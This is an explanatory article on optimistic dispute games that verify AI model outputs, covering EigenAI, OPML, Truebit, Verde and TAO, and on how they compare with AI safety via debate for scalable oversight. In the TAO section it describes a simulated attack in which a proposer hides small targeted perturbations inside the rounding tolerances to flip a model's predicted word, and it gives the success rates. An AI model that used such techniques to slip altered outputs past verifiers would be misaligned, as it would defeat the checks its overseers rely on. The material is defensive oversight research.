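# Optimistic dispute games for AI outputs and their relation to AI safety via debate

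## Accepting an AI output unless someone disputes it

An optimistic dispute game is a procedure for accepting a claim without checking it first. A proposer posts a result with a deposit, and the result becomes final unless someone objects within a fixed period. Anyone who objects becomes a challenger, a referee decides who is right, and the losing side forfeits money. Engineers first built these games for blockchains and have since adapted them to the outputs of AI models. AI safety via debate is a similar research proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person or a weaker model decides who won.

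Both designs assume that a weak referee can settle a large question if opponents narrow it to one small step. This works very well for some questions, but it is much less clear what either design achieves when an AI output is bad in a way no opponent can recognise.

A software company might want to release a 2,000-line program that will hold its customers' money. It pays for a security review by an AI agent, which reports that the program has no exploitable bug. Nobody at the company can confidently check the code, but the company still has to decide whether to rely on the report.

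### From posting to finality

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that could handle this order optimistically. The company first signs a request that fixes everything that could affect the output: the model, the exact software package, the type of graphics processor, the driver version, the rule for choosing each next word and the random seed. The request can also include a commitment to the program under review, a short hash that binds the company to one version of the code before anyone else has seen it.

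An operator, who is the proposer here, runs the model under those conditions to produce the report. The operator has already deposited a bond with EigenLayer, a system in which owners of the cryptocurrency ether pledge it as collateral for other services. The operator encrypts the request and the report and posts them to a public data store with a signed receipt containing a hash of each. The operator then cannot replace the report without being detected.

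Posting the report starts the challenge window, the period during which anyone can dispute the report before it becomes final. Optimistic acceptance means treating the report as valid unless a dispute succeeds within that window. Usually no one disputes the report, so it becomes final when the window closes, and only the operator has had to run the model.

A watcher who doubts the posted report can request a light audit or a full challenge. In a light audit, the cheaper option, a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun the request, and no penalty follows whatever they find. In a full challenge, the system samples a committee of verifiers in proportion to the money each has at stake. Each member reruns the entire request inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it is running, so that members can use the company's private data without reading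 it. They then compare their output with the posted one, byte by byte. If at least two thirds of the members find a match, the report stands. Otherwise, the operator forfeits its stake, a penalty called slashing, and the committee's majority output replaces the posted report.

Alves and colleagues correctly write that a single honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but for the fraud to be punished, they also assume that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the stake. Their committee can rerun the whole computation. In many dispute games the referee is much weaker, so the two sides must first bisect the computation, repeatedly halving the disputed part until one step remains.

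### Why accept first and check later

The weak referee is usually a blockchain, a record that many independent servers keep in agreement. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. The servers do not trust each other, so each repeats every computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rules out running a large AI model inside a smart contract. In *Game of Coding*, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) put the net computing power of such a system at about that of one desktop computer.

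Somebody else therefore has to do the heavy computation, and the blockchain needs a basis for accepting the answer. One option is a validity proof, a mathematical certificate that accompanies every result and is quick to verify but takes a lot of computation to produce. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues report that a single server can typically prove computations of around 100 million elementary operations, far fewer than modern AI workloads need. Alves and colleagues estimate that proving one full pass through a large language model takes minutes to hours. They are promoting a rival method, but both estimates suggest that large AI computations are hard to prove. Optimistic acceptance avoids this burden by doing the computationally heavy check only when someone asks for it.

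Blockchain engineers used this approach for payments and trading before anyone tried it on AI. They built optimistic rollups, which are separate systems that process transactions away from the main blockchain and post only the results there. The main blockchain accepts those results unless someone disputes them. On Arbitrum One, a large rollup attached to the Ethereum blockchain, someone posts a claim about the latest results roughly once an hour. Ethereum does not recompute the results, and anyone has about seven days to object to the claim.

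Arbitrum recommends a bond of 3,600 ether, roughly $9.2 million at the exchange rate it used, for anyone who posts these claims. It sizes the bond to exceed the cost of delay, because a dispute can hold up every pending withdrawal for an extra week. In October 2024 the system held about $3.4 billion, so a week's delay would have cost users about $3.27 million if they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere. Challengers put up money too, 555 and 79 ether at successive levels of the dispute, because otherwise anyone could force honest participants into endless work for free. With these settings, and assuming very high transaction fees, Arbitrum calculates that an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend.

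L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, a notice from an organisation that rates rollups, attributes the seven days to the risk of censorship. If a majority of Ethereum's validators conspired to keep a challenge off the blockchain, the community would need about six days to notice and to split off a version without them. The seventh day leaves time for the dispute itself. Finding an error accounts for little of the period, because Arbitrum's ordinary nodes recompute the results by default and should expose a false claim quickly. L2BEAT has since lowered its minimum to five days for rollups at an intermediate stage of decentralisation, reasoning that they already tolerate more likely threats than a conspiracy of validators.

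The calculation would be quite different for an AI-written security report. A reviewer might need weeks to find a bug, and a thief might find it a year later. A window that gives a challenger ample time to submit an objection may still be far too short for anyone to find grounds for one.

Waiting for disputes also has drawbacks, and some rollups are trying to avoid it. Base, another rollup, gives two reasons for replacing its optimistic system: withdrawals take at least seven days, and somebody must actively challenge every bad result, so a false one can become final if challengers run out of money. The replacement combines trusted hardware with zero-knowledge proofs, a form of validity proof, and went live in an upgrade on 28 May 2026, according to Base's *Overview*. Arbitrum's developers plan a less drastic change, in which a validity proof can confirm a result early and the dispute game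 remains in case no proof arrives. That change still needed a vote by the system's governing body when Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum ZK Settlement Plan Could Cut Withdrawals From Days To Hours* appeared.

Optimistic acceptance is losing some ground where proofs have become affordable, but they have not become so for large AI models, which are the focus of a proposal called *OPML* ("optimistic machine learning"). It uses almost the same procedure as rollups. A requester orders an AI task, a server performs it and posts the result, and a verifier who disagrees starts a dispute that ends with a smart contract checking one step. The developers reported running a language model with 7 billion parameters, about 26 gigabytes, on an ordinary PC without a graphics processor. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives seven days as the typical waiting time for this approach, the same as for rollups.

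### What a successful check establishes

If the security report survives a full challenge, the committee has confirmed only the execution claim, which is that the stated model produced this report from the stated input. The company was hoping to confirm the quality claim, which is that the report is right.

If line 1,204 of the program lets a customer withdraw the same money twice and the model misses it, the operator has done nothing wrong. Every verifier who reruns the request will get the same report with the same omission, because the processor, driver and seed were fixed to make reruns identical. A committee member who noticed the bug would still have to vote that the bytes match. Alves and colleagues promise that the system will penalise every misbehaviour, but they mean departures from the declared computation, so the promise doesn't cover a faithful run of a mistaken model.

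Even a perfect cryptographic proof that a model produced an answer leaves open whether the model deserves trust. For this reason, Allen and colleagues list "transparent AI = trustworthy AI" as a misconception. They still count computational integrity, the assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input, among the useful things that blockchain tools can offer AI.

That doesn't make the execution claim worthless. An operator might charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one, or run nothing and post a reassuring page of text. Some invented numbers show how much the proof buys. Let one program in five have an exploitable bug, and let the promised model miss 30% of those bugs and never raise a false alarm. If the operator posts a clean report without running anything, the chance that the program has a bug is still 20%. If the promised model really ran and found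 nothing, the chance is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 7%.

A proof of execution lets the company rely on the second figure, but no such proof can lower that figure below 7%. Getting below 7% requires someone to learn something about the program that the model did not find out.

Another approach is to check the output's quality directly. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* discusses one such scheme, Proof of Quality, in which a second model scores the output. However, a good score does not show which model produced the output. The scheme also invites cheating, because a system that optimises its outputs against a fixed scoring model tends to end up producing nonsense that scores well.

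A dispute game could also test the quality claim, and the security report suits this fairly well. "No exploitable bug" is a claim about every possible attack, so a single working attack refutes it. A challenger who found the flaw in line 1,204 could give the referee a short script that withdraws the money twice, and the referee would only have to run it. Much of the quality dispute would then reduce to a question about execution, but the script can be written only if somebody has found the flaw. Other faults are harder to settle this way. Two experts can disagree over whether some odd behaviour counts as a bug at all, and systems known as optimistic oracles send questions of that sort to a vote.

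### Supervising work that people cannot judge

AI safety researchers became interested in the quality claim through a different problem. Developers commonly train AI systems on human judgements of which outputs are good, and this stops working once people can no longer tell. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced its debate proposal, gave an agent working in computer security as one example of behaviour too complex for a person to evaluate. The company with its 2,000 lines is in a similar position.

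*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. If the full reasoning is too long for the judge, the agents can narrow their disagreement until they reach a point the judge can decide. The proposal depends on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments in each setting. Debate is mainly a way to train the agents, and once trained, an agent can answer without an opponent or a judge. A dispute game, by contrast, can be used to examine any output after the proposer has posted it.

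A dispute game and a debate over the security report have the same needs. The material is too large to argue about all at once, so the two sides need a way to narrow the dispute to one step of the model's computation or one line of the program. They also need a judge for what is left, which may be a smart contract, a committee, a person or a weaker model. Someone must have a reason to check. A debater has one because exposing the opponent's error is a way to win the training game, whereas a watcher in a dispute game spends time and computing power on results that will mostly be fine if the bonds deter cheating. Finally, whoever checks must be able to notice a fault. Checking the execution claim requires rerunning the computation and comparing bytes, while checking the quality claim requires a reader who can look at line 1,204 and see what the agent missed.

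## Narrowing a disputed computation to one step

The software company could send its audit request to two operators instead of one. If one report lists a bug at line 1,204 and the other lists none, at least one operator has not run the agreed model on the agreed input. The company can't settle the dispute by rerunning the model because it lacks the hardware. It could hire ten operators and believe the majority, but that fails if six of them collude.

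Cryptographers developed refereed delegation, an improvement on majority voting, well before anyone applied it to large AI models. A client with little computing power gives the same job to several servers and can work out the correct answer as long as one of them is honest. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) showed how to do this for any efficiently computable function. An earlier conference paper, *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), presented Quin, a prototype that applied the method to Windows programs on live cloud servers.

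### Searching for the disputed step

A running program moves through a sequence of states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, called its execution trace. Each state contains everything the next step depends on, such as the contents of memory and the program's current position. Both operators start from the same S₀ because the company fixed the model and the input, but their reports differ, so they end with different versions of Sₙ. Some step must therefore start from a state both operators accept and end in a state they dispute. At least one of them got that step wrong, and a referee who can carry out a single step can tell who did.

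If the trace is short, both operators can send all of it and the referee can look for the first difference. For a long trace, the referee uses binary search, starting by asking both operators for the computation's state at the midpoint. If their answers match, they agree on the start of the second half and still disagree about its end, so the second half must contain a disputed step. If their answers differ, the first half must contain one. The referee then asks about the midpoint of that half, and repeats this until only one step is left.

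Suppose the job takes 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576, and the dishonest operator departs from the correct computation at step 700,001. These are some of the rounds:

| Round | State compared | Do the operators agree? | Range still in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 524,288 | yes | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | no | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | yes | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | no | 655,360 to 720,896 |
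| 10 | 699,392 | yes | 699,392 to 700,416 |
| 20 | 700,001 | no | 700,000 to 700,001 |

After round 20, both operators accept state 700,000 and dispute state 700,001. The referee runs that one step to see whose result is right. Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so a computation with a trillion steps needs 40 rounds.

Lying about the midpoints as well doesn't help the dishonest operator. It only changes which step the search ends on, because every round leaves a range whose start both operators accept and whose end they dispute. If the other operator has answered truthfully throughout, the search ends at a correct state, with one correct and one incorrect claim about the next state.

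The state of a large program can take up gigabytes, which is too much to send to the referee twenty times. Each operator sends a commitment instead, usually the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, an operator cuts the state into small pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any piece of the state changes the root. To show later that the state contained a piece, the operator reveals the piece and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, and the referee recomputes the root from them. In *OPML*, the tree covers 4 gigabytes of memory in 32-byte pieces and has 27 levels, so a path takes 27 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte if each hash is also 32 bytes long.

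At the last step, the referee needs only the pieces of memory that the disputed instruction reads or changes. Those pieces, their paths, and the claimed result make up a fraud proof, which the referee can check as evidence that someone did a particular step wrongly.

### What the guarantee depends on

Refereed delegation needs only one honest operator, however many dishonest ones it faces, because the referee replays the disputed step. If there are more than two different answers, the referee can run the game between two operators at a time and keep the winner. The EigenAI committee decides by vote, so it needs honest verifiers to hold two thirds of the stake.

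The program has to be deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same next state. Otherwise two honest operators could disagree, and the search would end at a step that neither of them got wrong. The commitments also have to be binding, because an operator who could find two states with the same hash could commit to both and reveal whichever suited it at the end.

The honest operator has to recompute the whole trace, because the referee may ask about any midpoint. Someone who only suspects that a report is wrong cannot supply state 524,288 when the referee asks for it. Checking a posted result therefore takes about as much computation as producing it. The game saves work for the referee and for anyone who decides not to check.

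### From two servers to a challenge window

Refereed delegation makes the client pay at least two servers for every job. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) dropped this requirement in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. Their system, Truebit, optimistically accepts a solution from one party. If somebody signals an error, the computers that maintain Ethereum referee a "verification game" between the two sides. Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum and say that they later discovered it independently.

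The proposer posts Merkle roots for c states, evenly spaced across the disputed range. The challenger replies with the number of the first root that differs from its own, and the next round covers the interval just before that root. Until the last step, the referee checks only that the proposer posted c roots and that the challenger's number is between 1 and c. A side that misses a deadline loses at once, so a cheater can't escape by going silent. The game also works only if nobody can keep a player's messages off the blockchain, which Teutsch and Reitwießner assume.

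A computation of t steps takes log t / log c rounds, so a larger c means fewer rounds but more data on the blockchain. For the million-step job with 256-bit hashes, the search takes 20 rounds with c = 2 and adds about 1.3 kilobytes of roots and replies to the blockchain. With c = 16, it takes 5 rounds and 2.6 kilobytes, and with c = 1,024 it takes 2 rounds and 66 kilobytes. Having fewer rounds can be worth paying for the extra data, because a player who wants to stall can wait until just before the deadline in every round.

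Some computations don't need a binary search. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the example of multiplying two matrices, where each entry of the result is a sum of products. Suppose the correct entry is 2×5 + 3×1 + 4×2 = 21 and the proposer has posted 23. The challenger names this entry and posts its running totals, which are 0, 10, 13 and 21. The referee checks only that the totals start at 0 and end at something other than 23. The proposer must then point to a total that doesn't follow from the one before, and loses because there isn't one. If the proposer's entry had been right, a challenger could have reached a different number only through a false total, which the proposer could have pointed to. Either way, the referee checks at most one multiplication and one addition.

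*OPML* applies the binary search to AI models. In each round, the challenger posts its midpoint state and the proposer agrees or disagrees. For a computation of n steps, this leaves one instruction after ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, which a smart contract executes by simulating a simple processor. The developers compile the model's code twice, once to run fast on ordinary hardware and once into instructions for the simulated processor. But the simulated processor can handle only 4 gigabytes of memory, less than the 26-gigabyte model they ran, and it can't use a graphics processor.

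They avoid this by searching in two phases. A neural network is a graph of operations such as matrix multiplications, each using the results of earlier ones. The two sides first search over these operations, running them at full speed on normal hardware. When they find the disputed operation, they translate only that one into instructions and search those. If the million-step job consisted of 1,024 operations of 1,024 instructions each, each phase would take 10 rounds, so the total would still be 20, but the two sides would run only 1,024 instructions on the slow simulated processor instead of a million. A cheater might begin the second phase from a different state than the one agreed in the first, so *OPML* requires a zero-knowledge proof that the new starting state is built correctly from the old one.

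The developers call their security assumption "AnyTrust", meaning that one honest validator is enough to defeat a false result. If each of m validators is malicious with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one is honest with probability 1 − pᵐ. With ten validators and p = 0.5, this comes to 99.9%. The calculation seems too generous, because it assumes that every validator who isn't malicious reruns every result, and because validators who share software or a cloud provider can fail together. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to assume that even one person would check without being paid, so Truebit pays its checkers, partly by rewarding them for finding errors planted in the results.

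Even with an honest validator, dishonest ones can delay a correct result by starting disputes they are bound to lose. According to *OPML*, with m validators, the result becomes final within the time needed to run the program plus the time for m − 1 disputes.

### Why honest machines disagree

All of this assumes that honest parties get identical results, but with neural networks they often don't. Computers usually store a neural network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000.

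A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel threads, and different chips split them differently. Rounding can therefore give two honest operators with different chips slightly different states, starting early in the computation. A search for mismatched hashes would end at one of these harmless differences, and the referee would punish whichever operator's chip had rounded differently from the referee's.

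EigenAI avoids differences in results between machines by making everyone use the same type of processor and the same driver. *OPML* uses fixed-point arithmetic, which has a set number of digits after the point, and software that performs floating-point operations identically on every machine. Its developers expect fixed-point arithmetic to reduce accuracy slightly. Of two later systems, Verde makes different chips produce exactly the same bits, while TAO lets their results differ slightly.

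### Verde: making every machine agree

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) returns to the original setting, in which a client gives the same job to two or more providers and can act as referee if they disagree. It covers training a model as well as running it. The referee first looks for the training step at which the providers diverged, and then for the single operator within that step, meaning one of the basic operations in the network's graph, such as a matrix multiplication.

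Providers save checkpoints only at intervals because hashing the model's full state after every training step would be slow. Each hash takes about 2.5 seconds for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. Suppose training takes 8,000 steps and each provider saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. Both providers send all 20 hashes in one message, because Arun and colleagues found this more efficient than a binary search for fewer than 100 hashes. The referee finds the first mismatch, and the providers rerun the 400 steps leading up to it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps still in dispute, saving a checkpoint after each one.

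In this example the providers repeat about 420 steps, or 5% of the training. Arun and colleagues calculate that saving 100 checkpoints at each level would reduce the repeated work to about 1%, but for the 8-billion-parameter model this would take a few terabytes of storage instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

The referee now has one training step to examine, made up of the operators that compute the model's output and those that then adjust its parameters. For each operator, a provider makes a record of what the operator does, which other operators it connects to, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Both providers send the hashes of these records in order, and the referee finds the first pair that differ. The checkpoint hash from the first phase is the Merkle root of the same records, which stops a provider from changing its records between phases.

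Both providers then reveal their record for the disputed operator. If they disagree about how the operator fits into the network, the referee checks the model the client specified. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operator, where both sides have already committed to its value. The referee runs the operator itself only when the records differ only in the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If that is still too much, the parties can split the operator into smaller ones and continue the search.

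None of this works unless honest providers get identical bits. Verde relies for this on RepOps, a library of reproducible operators. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps lets the chip compute different entries in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry in a fixed order. This can leave part of the chip idle. Arun and colleagues are inconsistent about how much time it costs. Their introduction puts the overhead at under 30% for large matrix products, but their benchmarks show about 35% on a T4 graphics processor and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. The overhead for complete models varies even more:

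| Model | Graphics processor | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |

The overhead of around 60% that Arun and colleagues highlight therefore applies to a small Llama model on one good chip. At that rate, having two providers do a job costs about 3.2 times as much as one normal run. Training the same model on a T4 would cost about 9.5 times as much. Even that is much cheaper than cryptographic proofs, which Arun and colleagues estimate cost at least 10,000 times as much as the computation itself.

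Verde cannot yet handle a current commercial model, because RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single graphics processor, and developers usually run large models at lower precision across many processors. Ethereum's smart contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic, so Arun and colleagues leave a blockchain version of the referee to future work. Like any refereed delegation, Verde does not guarantee that the accepted answer is right if every provider is dishonest.

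### TAO: accepting small differences

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) designed *TAO* to let people run models with their normal software and to accept a result if it is close enough to what other hardware would produce. To define "close enough", they ran each model on four types of Nvidia graphics processor, using 50 inputs, and recorded how far apart the chips' results were at each operator in the model. They took the largest differences at a range of percentiles and multiplied them by three to leave a margin. The model's owner commits to these thresholds in advance, so nobody can adjust them during a dispute.

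A challenger can start a dispute during the challenge window if it reruns the model and its result differs from the proposer's by more than the thresholds allow. The proposer divides the network into N slices and commits to each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger reruns the slices and picks the first whose output is too far from its own. The proposer then divides that slice into N parts, and the two repeat the process until one operator remains.

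Yao and colleagues tested this on networks with roughly 1,000 to 5,000 operators. With N = 2, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds, about as many as a binary search would take. For BERT-large, an older language model, raising N to 12 cut the rounds from about 11 to about 3. During the dispute, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one full pass through the network requires.

A whole dispute used about 2 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. By contrast, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices directly in a smart contract would use more than 3 billion gas, according to *OPML*.

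TAO slows a model very little when nobody disputes the result. The software settings it requires increased the response time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by 0.3%, while RepOps nearly doubled the running time of a Llama model of about the same size. The models and test conditions differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The tolerance means a cheater can try to pass off small changes as rounding error. How large those changes can be depends on which of TAO's two tests decides the last step. One uses a theoretical bound derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. When a computer adds k + 1 numbers, the worst possible rounding error is about k × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. Rounding errors seldom all have the same sign, so Yao and colleagues prefer a probabilistic bound of about 4 × u × √k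 times the same sum, which holds at least 99.93% of the time if the errors are independent and average zero. For k = 4,096, the worst-case bound is 0.024% of the sum of absolute values and the probabilistic bound is 0.0015%, which is 16 times tighter.

The other test uses the thresholds calibrated on real chips. These are much tighter still, because the differences Yao and colleagues measured in the two language models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

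They then simulated an attack in which the proposer knows all the thresholds and uses an optimisation algorithm to choose tiny changes throughout the network. These changes push the model towards a different word or label, and each one stays within the permitted range. The table gives the highest success rate for any group of targets. ResNet-152 is an image classifier.

| Model | Calibrated thresholds | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
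| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against the calibrated thresholds, even when Yao and colleagues made them three times looser, and 1,000 honest runs triggered no false disputes. This is encouraging, but they attacked only 1,250 targets under these thresholds, so a true success rate of around 0.2% could have gone unnoticed, and someone might design a better attack. The 2.4% for Qwen3-8B is more worrying than it looks, because it is the chance of changing one predicted word to a chosen alternative. A cheater with a long report to alter could look for the weakest spot, and changing one word might be enough to reverse the report's conclusion.

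It would therefore be safer to use the calibrated thresholds for the final step of every dispute, but a smart contract can't apply them on its own. The thresholds are based on how real graphics processors behave, so someone has to run the operator on one and compare the results. Because the proposer and the challenger both have a reason to lie about the results, TAO gives the job to a committee whose members each rerun the operator and vote. This works only if most of the members are honest.

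Some disputes don't need the committee. If the proposer's output falls outside the theoretical bound, the proposer can't produce a valid proof that it falls inside, and loses without a vote. According to Yao and colleagues, swapping in a different model typically causes errors large enough to exceed this bound. The committee votes on outputs that fall within the bound but look suspicious by the calibrated thresholds, which is where a careful cheater would aim. One honest challenger is therefore enough to defeat crude cheating, but defeating subtle cheating also requires an honest majority on the committee. Its members rerun only one operator, whereas EigenAI's committee members rerun the whole request.

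TAO works only where challengers can rerun the model, which usually requires public weights. A new chip or software update can also push honestly computed results outside the thresholds, so somebody has to keep recalibrating the thresholds.

### What the company learns about its audit report

Suppose a model like Qwen3-8B wrote the audit report, and a watcher reruns the request and gets a different report. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. Yao and colleagues suggest first searching for the earliest disputed pass and then searching inside it. For a report of 1,024 tokens, the first search would take 10 rounds and the second about 13. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand how to choose between two almost equally likely tokens, because a harmless rounding difference could otherwise cause two honest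 runs to produce different reports.

After 23 rounds, only one operation out of several million is left to check. If the service provider ran a cheaper model or deleted a warning from the report, the search will very probably end at a step the provider can't defend. The company then knows that the report didn't come from the model it paid for.

If the model itself missed the bug at line 1,204, the search is no more help than EigenAI's committee. The challenger's trace then matches the operator's throughout, apart from rounding, so there is no step whose starting state both sides accept and whose result they dispute. To dispute the quality claim, they would need to break down the argument that the program is safe instead of the computation that produced the report.

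## Debate as a refereed game, and how it matches a dispute game

AI safety via debate breaks the argument into smaller parts. The software company could have two AI systems debate whether its program has an exploitable bug, under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

The debaters are usually called Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice answers that the program is safe, and Bob answers that line 1,204 lets a customer withdraw the same money twice. Alice replies that a check on line 1,190 blocks the second withdrawal. Bob replies that the program pays out before it updates the customer's balance, so a second request sent quickly enough will pass the check. The judge now has to read about fifteen lines instead of 2,000.

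This works only if the debaters can't misquote the program. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. If the company has committed to its program with a Merkle root, the judge can check each quoted line against that root, as a referee checks a piece of memory in a dispute game.

Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Bob may suspect five bugs, but he only has to demonstrate one. Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, and a debater who replaces its argument with a new one loses. They compare this to Go, where the best move depends on a vast tree of possible games, but one game between strong players is good evidence about the whole tree.

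### Why a weak judge can decide hard questions

To see how far debate could go in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If an agent gives it evidence, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a working attack of a given length exists. Letting an opponent reply extends the range of questions it can answer, and so does each additional reply.

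If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate covers every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps.

Any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a formula in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. Here is a short one, in which each letter stands for 0 or 1:

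There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that (x or y) and (y ≠ z).

Alice says this is true and Bob says it is false. Alice chooses the "there is" letters and Bob chooses the "for every" letter.

1. Alice chooses x = 1, which makes "x or y" true whatever Bob does.
2. Bob chooses y = 0.
3. Alice chooses z = 1, which differs from y.
4. The judge fills in the values, gets (1 or 0) and (0 ≠ 1), and finds that both parts are true. Alice wins.

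If Bob had chosen y = 1, Alice would have chosen z = 0 and still won. If Alice had opened with x = 0, Bob would have chosen y = 0 and won. Alice can therefore always win with best play, which is what it means for the formula to be true. If she had to choose z before Bob chose y, the formula would be false, because Bob could make y equal to z.

With 60 letters, checking every combination would take 2⁶⁰ evaluations, more than a billion billion. The debate takes 60 moves, and the judge evaluates the formula once.

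The judge's verdict is reliable only if both sides play perfectly. Alice had to look ahead to know that x = 1 was right, and with 60 letters she might have to search a huge number of combinations. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

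Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of such problems, because it still runs on a physical computer. They think its advantage over people will come more from what it has learned about the world. If they are right, PSPACE is a poor measure of what debate can supervise in practice. The theorem would still show that a judge can be much weaker than the debaters without limiting what the game can decide.

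### Bisection in a debate

Some of the examples in the 2018 paper are bisection games. In one, Alice states how many prime numbers there are in some range. She then splits her count between the two halves of the range, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half. There are 31 primes below 128. If Alice says 32, the debate could go like this:

| Round | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Range Bob disputes |
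| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 and 14 | 18 and 13 | 64 to 127 |
| 2 | 7 and 7 | 6 and 7 | 64 to 95 |
| 3 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 80 to 95 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 88 to 95 |
| 5 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 88 to 91 |
| 6 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 90 to 91 |
| 7 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 91 |

In each round, the judge checks that Alice's two counts add up to the number she gave before. At the end she has to claim that 91 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 × 13. Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but then she would have been caught at a different number.

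Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a long simulation. Alice gives the final state and the state halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. This closely resembles Truebit's verification game, where the proposer posts intermediate states and the challenger picks the interval to dispute.

The debate version can in principle handle far longer computations than a dispute game. A debate about a simulation of 2³⁰⁰ steps would take 300 rounds, but no computer could run the simulation, so only an unbounded debater could know its state halfway through. In a dispute game, an honest proposer has already run the whole computation, and an honest challenger can rerun it.

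Both versions need a deterministic computation. If a simulation involves coin tosses, Alice can report that 100 tosses all came up heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a wrong step, even though the chance of the whole sequence is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. EigenAI avoids this problem by fixing the random seed in advance. Irving and colleagues considered the same fix for debate, but they doubted that practical agents could learn to play the resulting game, especially when small changes have large effects.

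### Reading 23 bits of a debate

Cross-examination replaces the many rounds of bisection with one long statement and one short reply. A team at OpenAI worked on the idea in late 2019, according to *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), uses cross-examination to calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read.

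The computation can be written as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND and OR, that each take two bits and produce one. Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If the true output is 1 and Alice has written 0, at least one gate must be wrong in this way, because a list with no errors would have ended in 1. If Alice writes 1 for the output, she contradicts her own claim, and Bob can point to that.

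The judge reads the number of the gate Bob chose, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. In a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. If Bob points to an AND gate for which Alice wrote inputs of 1 and 0 and an output of 1, the judge can see that she is wrong without reading anything else. For a circuit of any size, the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read.

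They also describe a game in which Alice doesn't have to write the long list. It starts at the circuit's output. If the last gate is an AND gate and Alice says its value is 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, so she points to that input. If that input comes from an OR gate, both of the OR gate's inputs must be 0 for Alice to be right, so Bob points to one that he says is 1. Alice and Bob continue back through the circuit until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up.

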